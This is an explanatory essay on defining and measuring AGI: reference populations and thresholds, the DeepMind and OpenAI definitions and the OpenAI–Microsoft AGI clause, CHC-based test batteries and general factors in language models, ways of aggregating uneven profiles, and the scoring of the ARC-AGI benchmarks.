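1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game against a player with rating B, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Imagine a program with a rating of 1500, and suppose that this is exactly the median rating in the chess clubs of some country. Nobody disputes how well the program plays. Does it play at human level?

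A chess program rated about 1500 plays far above human level if the reference population is all adults, since most people do not know the rules. Among club members with the same average rating, it is average. Against grandmasters rated 2500, the Elo formula predicts that it would score about one point in every 300 games. A commenter on the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggested using the median human after a month of training. If such people reach a rating of about 1000, the program would take roughly 95% of the points against them.

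The result also depends on the test conditions. Suppose the program plays equally well at any speed, while people play better with more time. It would beat the average club member in one-minute games but lose when each player had a day per move. If the people may consult a chess engine, they will win every game, but we will learn little about their own skill. Pay can also change a human baseline, because volunteers with nothing at stake may play carelessly. Jones and Bergen say that interrogators in their own experiment might have caught more machines if they had been paid for correct verdicts.

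The verdict also depends on how the task is defined. "Playing chess" may mean winning games, but a club might also expect its average member to explain to a child why a move was bad, or to notice that an opponent is cheating. A program that can only output moves can do neither. Finally, the threshold can change the verdict even when everything else stays the same, because the program reaches the club's median but falls short of its best tenth.

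All this is for one ability with an excellent measure. A definition of general intelligence also has to combine many abilities. Majumdar shows what a precise version would require: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. One can then define generality as the machine's average performance,

G = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

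where sᵢ is the score on task i within the budget and pᵢ is the probability that task i comes up. Alternatively, one can require the machine to reach a set score on all but a small fraction of tasks. Suppose that a machine scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth. If all ten are equally likely, its average is 0.9, which sounds general. If the tenth task is keeping track of what a customer said yesterday, and it makes up 60% of the work at some company, the average there is 0.4. The machine also fails any rule that allows failure on only one task in twenty. Nothing about the machine differs between these verdicts.

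### Skilled adults, school-leavers and the economy

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system reaches the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system is better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and Deep Blue is an example of a narrow Virtuoso.

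The ladder lets people say that a system has improved without announcing AGI. It is cruder about breadth, which it classes only as "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to having only these two options and proposed five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the reference population changes with the task, from chess players for chess to translators for translating contracts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same company, uses the same population for every task. It proposes testing machines on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary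 school. The people and the machines would get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more select standard, the "well-educated adult".

The imaginary chess program would get very different ratings against the two DeepMind populations. Among skilled adults, if that means club members, it is at the 50th percentile, which just qualifies as Competent. Among all adults who finished secondary school, it would be near the top. This need not be a flaw in either framework, because they have different uses. Deciding whether to replace a translator with a machine requires a comparison with translators, while finding out whether a machine's memory is weak by human standards requires a broad sample of people.

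Burnell and colleagues also propose a profile instead of a single score, showing what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each faculty. A machine above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each, while one below the median on even one faculty probably cannot do some things that most people can. They considered requiring the machine to beat the best person in the sample, but the top score depends heavily on who took part, and its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Their most demanding example is therefore the 99th percentile on all ten, and even then they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

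It is hard to test people and machines under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. Psychologists, however, usually don't let people use tools during tests. If the machine has a built-in calculator and the people have none, the comparison favours the machine. If everyone gets a calculator, the test no longer measures arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the same model will seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

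OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition has the advantage of being about something people care about, and "highly autonomous" excludes machines that need constant human help. But the Charter does not specify whether the systems must outperform average workers, the people who now do each job, or the best of those people.

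"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 100 workers: 60 cleaners and carers who earn $20,000 each, and 40 lawyers and programmers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that outperforms only the lawyers and programmers can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs earn 77% of the wages. It is an AGI only if "most" refers to pay rather than jobs. The answer could also change once people start using the machine. If it makes legal work nearly free, legal work's share of wages will fall, and the work left to people will account for a larger share.

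Even careful readers change the Charter's definition when they repeat it. Fortune (2025) described AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. The Charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, so its definition covers jobs such as cleaning. It also requires the system to outperform humans, not just match them.

### When a contract depended on AGI

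The Charter's vagueness mattered more once money depended on it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. OpenAI therefore had a reason to find that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had just as much reason to disagree.

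In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This threshold is more definite than "most economically valuable work", although someone would still have to judge whether the systems could earn that sum before they had done so. It is a poor definition of intelligence, because a narrow system that was certain to sell extremely well could meet it, while a brilliant system that competitors were certain to match within a month might not.

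The companies tried a different solution on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe a test. The panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a claim but could not decide on its own that AGI had arrived. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032, whether or not AGI had been reached.

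In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed, but two months later they dropped the AGI clause. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that the new deal had dropped it.

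When Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment or licence in the announced terms depended on whether he was right. The expert panel never had to rule on a declaration. To do so, the experts would have had to choose a population, a set of tasks and a threshold, none of which the companies had announced, knowing that the choice could be worth billions of dollars to one side or the other.

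### Definitions that most people would fail

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that many of these standards are too high. People often define AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Because "a human" here means any human, the machine has to match the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at novels, which no person has ever been able to do. The post objects that people present this as a human-level milestone, then call AGI distant because machines have not reached it. It proposes calling a machine AGI once the machine can do what the average person can, and keeping "artificial superintelligence" for machines that match or beat the best people at everything.

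The objection applies to more definitions than it first seems to. No individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, since a good surgeon is usually not a good electrician or translator. Even scoring above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties is unusual. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Because scores on mental tests are correlated, the true share would be higher, but still less than half. A machine that is average at everything therefore has more even abilities than most people.

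One commenter under the post drew the opposite conclusion, that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. The commenter argued that most people cannot do the things that make humanity powerful, such as designing aircraft or proving theorems, and that writers had for years used "AGI" for machines that could. Applying the word to something much weaker would mislead everyone who had read their warnings. The post's author replied that the gravest of those warnings had been about superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about a word. If the aim is to forecast how machines will affect science or employment, the best people in each field are a sensible standard, even though no single person meets it. But it is then misleading to call the standard "human-level", or to treat a machine's failure to meet it as proof that the machine lacks general intelligence. People fail it too, and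 they were usually chosen as the standard because they are the clearest examples of general intelligence.

A standard based on training falls between the two. The commenter who brought up chess pointed out that the median human cannot play at all, yet people would expect an AGI to play reasonably well, and proposed requiring a machine to do every computer task as well as the median human with a month's training. This counts what people could learn as well as what they already know. A month is about right for chess but far too short for translating contracts, which takes years to learn. The post's author preferred "appropriate training", with the machine receiving the same training if it needs it. That is fairer, but for most professions nobody can measure how well the median human would perform after training. Law schools, for example, do not admit people at random, so the performance of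 practising lawyers does not show how the median adult would do after a legal education.

### Whether the choices carry values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choices like these are political and ethical as well as technical. They start from the idea that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another example. Calling someone healthy describes their body and also judges it to be in a good state, so people who disagree about what is good for the body will draw the line in different places.

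The taxonomy by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identifies value judgments in definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work, which they say assumes that other work is less valuable. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, which they find mysterious, since making coffee is no harder to test than writing an essay. Most definitions also compare a machine with an individual, although people solve most hard problems in groups, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the combined abilities of all humanity as a standard. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when researchers present such choices as purely technical, though they don't consider the choices themselves flaws. They want more people to have a say in them, especially the people AI is likely to harm.

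A defender of the Charter could reply that measuring paid work does not imply contempt for unpaid work. Economists leave a parent's care for a child out of gross domestic product without thinking it worthless, and anyone who wants to predict unemployment has to look at paid jobs. This reply works for forecasting, but less well for the Charter, which uses the definition to state OpenAI's mission. A company that describes its goal in terms of paid work indicates which abilities it most wants to build. Morris and colleagues rejected purely economic definitions and wanted tests to cover things that people value for other reasons.

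There are still facts about whether a machine qualifies, even though the choice of standard depends on values. Whether to compare a chess program with club members or grandmasters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Once club members are chosen, anyone can find out whether the program reaches their median by making it play. People with different values may choose different questions, but they can agree on the answer to each one. Public participation would help in choosing the standard. A citizens' assembly could reasonably decide that a definition for use in employment law should count care work, but somebody would still need to test the machines.

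Hanna and Bender (2025) are more suspicious. They argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology, and the $100 billion threshold is one of their examples. The contract is strong evidence for their view, since in it two companies defined AGI by the profits their investors were owed. Burnell and colleagues fit this account less well. They worked at Google DeepMind, which might like to announce AGI, yet they proposed secret test questions, independent audits and a profile that would expose a machine's worst faculty. Aguilera Briones argues more carefully that a definition its author profits from is suspect as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates, but is not false for that reason.

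## Do human ability categories fit machines?

Comparing a machine with people across the whole range of thinking requires dividing thinking into parts. Psychologists have spent more than a century doing this for people, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their categories. But psychologists found those categories by studying how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways.

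### How psychologists find abilities

The common factor that Boring relied on goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed it in 1904 to explain why scores on different mental tests correlate. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Between two ability tests it averages about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Spearman called the factor general intelligence, or g, and the theory fits in one equation:

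x = λg + e

Here x is a person's score on a test, in standard deviations above or below the average, and g is their standing on the general factor. The loading, λ, is how strongly the score depends on that factor, and e is everything else that affects the score, including special skills and luck.

Nobody can observe g, so psychologists work out each test's loading on it from the correlations between tests. If the tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory, vocabulary should correlate 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.40 with memory, and arithmetic should correlate 0.35 with memory. Working backwards from those correlations, the square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The square of a loading is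 also the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 25%, or 46% on average. In real samples of people the average is usually 40 to 50%.

Adding a fourth test lets the psychologist check the theory. If a reading test correlates 0.42 with arithmetic and 0.30 with memory, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate 0.48 with vocabulary. If that last correlation is 0.70 instead, reading and vocabulary have something extra in common, and the psychologist adds a narrower factor for verbal ability. This kind of work is called factor analysis.

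Decades of research on human abilities led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels. The top level is a general factor. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and visual processing, and the bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities.

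Psychologists still disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a statistical g, which only summarises the correlations between test scores, from a psychological g, a real capacity that causes them. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations would appear even without such a capacity if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests happened to share some.

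Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. If all adults remembered the previous day equally well, their scores on a test of that memory would not vary and so could not correlate with anything, however much people relied on it. "General" also means something different in psychology than in "AGI". Psychologists find the general factor among people of low ability as well as high, so general intelligence in their sense is a pattern across a population and does not require any particular level of skill.

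### A score out of 100

The most detailed attempt to apply the CHC model to machines is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop the model. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as smell, touch and dexterity, regroups the rest into ten domains, and gives each 10% of the total score.

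| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

The battery is a list of tasks on which anyone can grade a machine by hand. Some are trivial for people, such as counting the r's in "raspberry" or saying what happened in a film. Others are school examinations. A machine earns one science point for the top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points for top marks in at least two. Part of the reasoning score comes from Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. A machine earns no points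 below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. Testers score it once on pictures and once on verbal descriptions.

A full score requires mastery of all ten domains, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than they would expect of someone with a college degree. So the standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests.

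The battery gives no extra points for exceeding its highest standard. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, which cover competition problems for schoolchildren and some university calculus. A machine that also proved every open conjecture in mathematics would still get ten. If we could measure ability on a scale where 10 is the required standard, a machine with 1,000 in mathematics and 5 in every other domain would score 55%, lower than the 64% for a machine with 10 in mathematics and 6 in every other domain.

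The cap is reasonable if the aim is to find out how much of the human range a machine covers, since without it a machine could make up for having no memory by being brilliant at mathematics. But the cap also makes the score a poor measure of how powerful a machine is, because two machines with the same score could differ enormously in what they can do.

GPT-5's score of 57% is also out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although models had improved a great deal. On a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. Nobody can convert that gain into points on the CHC battery, because the index does not measure the same ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues had thought it unlikely that a model would score 100% within a year.

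### What the battery borrows from psychology

CHC organizes broad abilities by the correlations between people's test scores, and fluid reasoning is especially important because it predicts performance on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "this correlation does not necessarily hold for AI systems", and they weight all ten domains equally because they do not know which matter most in a machine. They have therefore borrowed psychology's list of abilities without the statistics that justified it. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes CHC, which psychologists developed independently of any dispute about AI, from the adaptation of its tests and the choice of weights, which are recent decisions that need defending.

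Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also start from human psychology but propose a different list. Their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The researchers leave out speed, which CHC treats as an ability, partly because a machine's speed depends on its hardware and network connection. They also expect that some parts of human cognition will not be relevant to machines and that machines will have processes people lack.

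GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, on tasks such as recalling what a user discussed yesterday. Companies often get round this weakness by giving the model a very long text to read each time, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as memory, arguing that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that last for weeks.

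People use workarounds too, and someone who keeps a good diary may manage better than someone with a good memory. The rule against workarounds is also hard to apply consistently. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is using its skill with text to make up for weak logic, and the testers ran GPT-5 in a mode that allowed this. The practical part of the argument is stronger, and researchers can test it by seeing whether a model with a notebook can do a job for a month without losing track. If it can, its lack of human-style memory hardly matters for that job.

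### When the same test measures different things

Giving a human test to a machine assumes measurement invariance, the condition that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way for humans and machines. If that condition fails, equal scores may not mean equal ability.

Imagine an arithmetic test made up of word problems in English. Among fluent readers, the average score at each level of arithmetic ability is

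score = 20 + 10 × ability

Among recent immigrants who read English slowly, it is

score = 10 + 10 × ability

A score of 70 then corresponds to an ability of 5 in a fluent reader and 6 in an immigrant. The slope relating scores to ability could also differ between the groups, perhaps because the hardest questions use the hardest English. In that case, a ten-point gap between two immigrants would reflect a different gap in ability than a ten-point gap between two fluent readers.

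*Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, treats invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. The strong form requires the loadings (slopes), starting points and amount of random noise to match across populations. A weaker form requires only equal loadings. Researchers check for invariance by estimating these quantities separately in each population.

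Researchers have tested invariance in language models mostly with personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews similar failures. In one study, models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so a habit of agreeing distorts them far more than it would distort an arithmetic test. These results show that invariance can fail badly, but not that it fails for ability.

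Human ability categories may also fit machines poorly. People's abilities correlate partly because people have the same kind of brain, and because good schooling and good health help with many skills at once. A machine's abilities need not correlate in this way, since a company can train a model on chess and nothing else. Digit span, in McCarthy's example, tells psychologists something about a child's other abilities but almost nothing about a computer's.

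### Language models have a general factor too

The argument so far is hypothetical, but researchers can also treat language models like people taking a set of tests and measure how their scores correlate across the tests. They usually find a general factor, and it is often stronger than the one found in humans.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. These results count against the view that a language model's skills are unrelated to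 one another.

The broad abilities in the middle of the CHC model have not transferred as well. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four of these abilities, but their statistical model gave two of them negative variances, which are impossible. They did find one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The poor fit may be partly due to how they classified the tests. HellaSwag, which they classed as fluid reasoning, correlated 0.95 with a test they classed as reading.

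Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind framework, found yet another structure when he, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next word). No CHC ability corresponds to language modelling. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so training that helps one ability may harm another. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor, and the exact number of factors is uncertain.

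### What the general factor might be

If you gave a vocabulary test to every child in a school, the taller children would know more words, because they are older. Language models also differ in size and age, and newer, larger ones tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in models' scores is largely a stand-in for size, which has no equally powerful counterpart among people. When Kearns accounted for size separately in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the remaining abilities predicted scores on new tests better.

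Model size probably does not fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the two shared about 29% of their variation. Release date does not fully explain it either. Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results on the five benchmarks used for the main analysis. The first component, which is similar to a general factor, accounted for 90% of the variation, and still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time. But scores could also rise together because the models had similar designs and overlapping training data, or because their developers were aiming at the same benchmarks.

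Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also reports that after removing the general component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs between skills. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. When five tests contribute about equally to it, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model with a high remainder on one test must have low remainders on others. The average correlation would be about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. The pattern may still be informative,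 since competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated.

Even if a general factor among machines is real and lasting, it would not put machines and people on one scale. A strong factor within a group shows only that some members of that group are better than others at most things. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer, and nobody concludes from this that human intelligence tests would work on those animals.

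It is also compatible with a weakness that every machine shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model did, the scores would not vary, so the domain would drop out of a factor analysis. A researcher who looked only at correlations among models would think they were well-rounded, even though a user would notice that none of them could remember last week's conversation.

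### How to add up an uneven profile

A machine has an uneven profile if it is above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. Anyone who gives it a single score has to decide how far its strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

Take two imaginary systems, scored out of 100 in four domains. One is excellent at everything except memory, and the other is mediocre throughout.

| | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
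|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 56.2 | 10 |
| Even system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four, and by this measure the uneven system scores much higher. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root. The uneven system's product is 10,000,000, so its geometric mean is about 56.2, which is lower than the even system's. If only the weakest domain counts, the even system scores much higher.

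Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single score that punishes unevenness, and starts from a formula that includes all the usual averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which would give the uneven system 30.8. Fourati's score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total in the table of domains.)

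These low scores depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would raise the mean to about 39%, even though a model that remembers 1% of what it should is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing. Fourati adds that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on two tests can be close by accident, and ARC's designers could have raised the scores on their test by including easier puzzles.

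Fourati is right that some abilities cannot replace others. An assistant who forgets every instruction overnight will do a month-long job badly, however brilliant their work on any one day. But GPT-5 also scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement, which a translator doesn't need. The formula treats all the domains alike, so no value of p distinguishes a crippling weakness from a harmless one.

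People with uneven profiles also show why it is risky to define general intelligence by the weakest domain. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, graduated from college and wrote books, but she would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing, and so zero under the minimum rule. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Psychologists did not conclude that he had lost his general intelligence, though he needed someone to look after him for the rest of his life.

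### People on a machine's battery

GPT-6 Astra's published results look very uneven. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores come from different tests, so they don't mean that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automation.

The percentages can't support that without human baselines. Most people would score close to zero on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and adding enough easy tasks to AutomationBench could raise Astra's score from 41.4% to 90%.

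The software around a model can also change its profile of strengths and weaknesses. Astra got its higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues might regard that as a workaround for poor memory. Someone who thinks of the model and its software as one system would say the software just let Astra continue its earlier reasoning.

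Suppose researchers drew up the battery from what language models do well. Its ten equally weighted domains might include predicting the next word, translating between fifty languages, writing software, knowing facts from every university subject, and answering detailed questions about a 500-page document a minute after first seeing it. Predicting the next word is a serious candidate, since Burnell, Hao and colleagues found a factor for it. Full marks would require matching a good model from 2025.

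A well-educated adult would do badly on this battery. Someone who spoke three languages and knew one subject well would get a few points, and most people would get nothing for the document. The testers would not allow a dictionary or a search engine, since these hide how little people know. A person would get no credit for remembering their childhood or finding their way home, because the battery would have no domain for these abilities. The testers would report that humans have a jagged profile, with serious deficits in basic abilities.

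The human battery is still useful. Jobs, homes and conversations developed around what people can do, so a machine's gaps on the battery are a fair guide to where it will struggle in those settings. The reversed battery would be a poor guide to whether a person could do a job. But "jagged" describes how one kind of system compares with another, and a machine's profile can look uneven even if the machine is as general as a person. To compare their generality, researchers would need to test abilities that matter to any problem-solver, whatever it finds easy. The ability to learn something new is a plausible candidate.

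## Measuring learning speed against people

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can use enough training data or hand-built knowledge to make a machine as good as they like at one task without making it any better at learning the next.

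Suppose two people take up chess and both reach a rating of 1500, one after 200 games and the other after 5,000 games and years of coaching. They play equally well, but the first is the more efficient learner and would probably make faster progress at a new game. A program that looked up the best move for every position in a stored table would beat them both, and by Chollet's definition it would have almost no intelligence. Roughly, the definition is

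intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks, with more weight for tasks that differ more from anything the system has met before. Chollet's full version measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. No general method can compute those lengths, so he also designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

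### Where people come in

The formula does not mention humans, but its denominator is hard to calculate because nobody can list everything a person or a language model already knows. Chollet's solution was to use puzzles that require only "core knowledge", the basic understanding people have from birth or early childhood. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version of the test, lists what this includes: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go". If everyone starts with the same core knowledge, differences in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

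Limiting a test to human core knowledge puts people on an equal footing with one another, but not necessarily with machines. A language model has read far more than any person and lacks the innate human expectation that things fall. If a machine could easily think in twelve dimensions, such a test would not reveal this ability.

ARC's designers also look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and they set 100% at a human level of performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Aguilera Briones points out that this standard compares a machine with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle by how much data each needs. Developers should therefore find it hard to meet the standard just by adding training data.

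They may have found a way with the first two versions. In both, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

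The foundation suspects that companies have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3, ARC's code for that color, although nobody had told it the code. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, millions of times. All this practice belongs in the denominator of Chollet's fraction, but outsiders can't measure it.

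### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. In one game, the player has to move around a map, transform a symbol until it matches another object, and bring it to that object. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

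The score depends on how many actions the player uses in a first attempt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides these actions into exploration, which reveals the rules, and execution, which carries out a plan. A player who tries things at random will need many more actions than one who quickly understands the game.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a machine can reason at great length between moves without lowering it. The designers acknowledge that they could also have measured time, computing power or risk, and that using actions to stand for all of them was a matter of opinion. They leave out experience outside the game, such as a person's childhood or a model's training, and assume that core knowledge is enough.

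### How the score works

For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the machine takes. The technical report gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

With a human baseline of 10 actions, this produces the following scores.

| Machine's actions | h/a | Score by the equation | Score by the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
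| 5 | 2 | 132% | 115% |

The two columns differ in the last row because the equation limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 1.3225. Elsewhere in the technical report, and in ARC Prize's documentation, the highest possible level score is 115%. In an official run, the machine in the first row would score zero, because the foundation saves money by stopping a run when the machine has used five times the human number of actions, which here is 50.

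On either reading, a machine that needs five actions scores no higher than one that needs a single action. Most of the remaining bonus disappears when the levels are combined. Each level is weighted by its number, so level two counts twice as much as level one, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. A machine that matches the human baseline's efficiency on every level therefore gets the same score as one that needs half as many actions on each.

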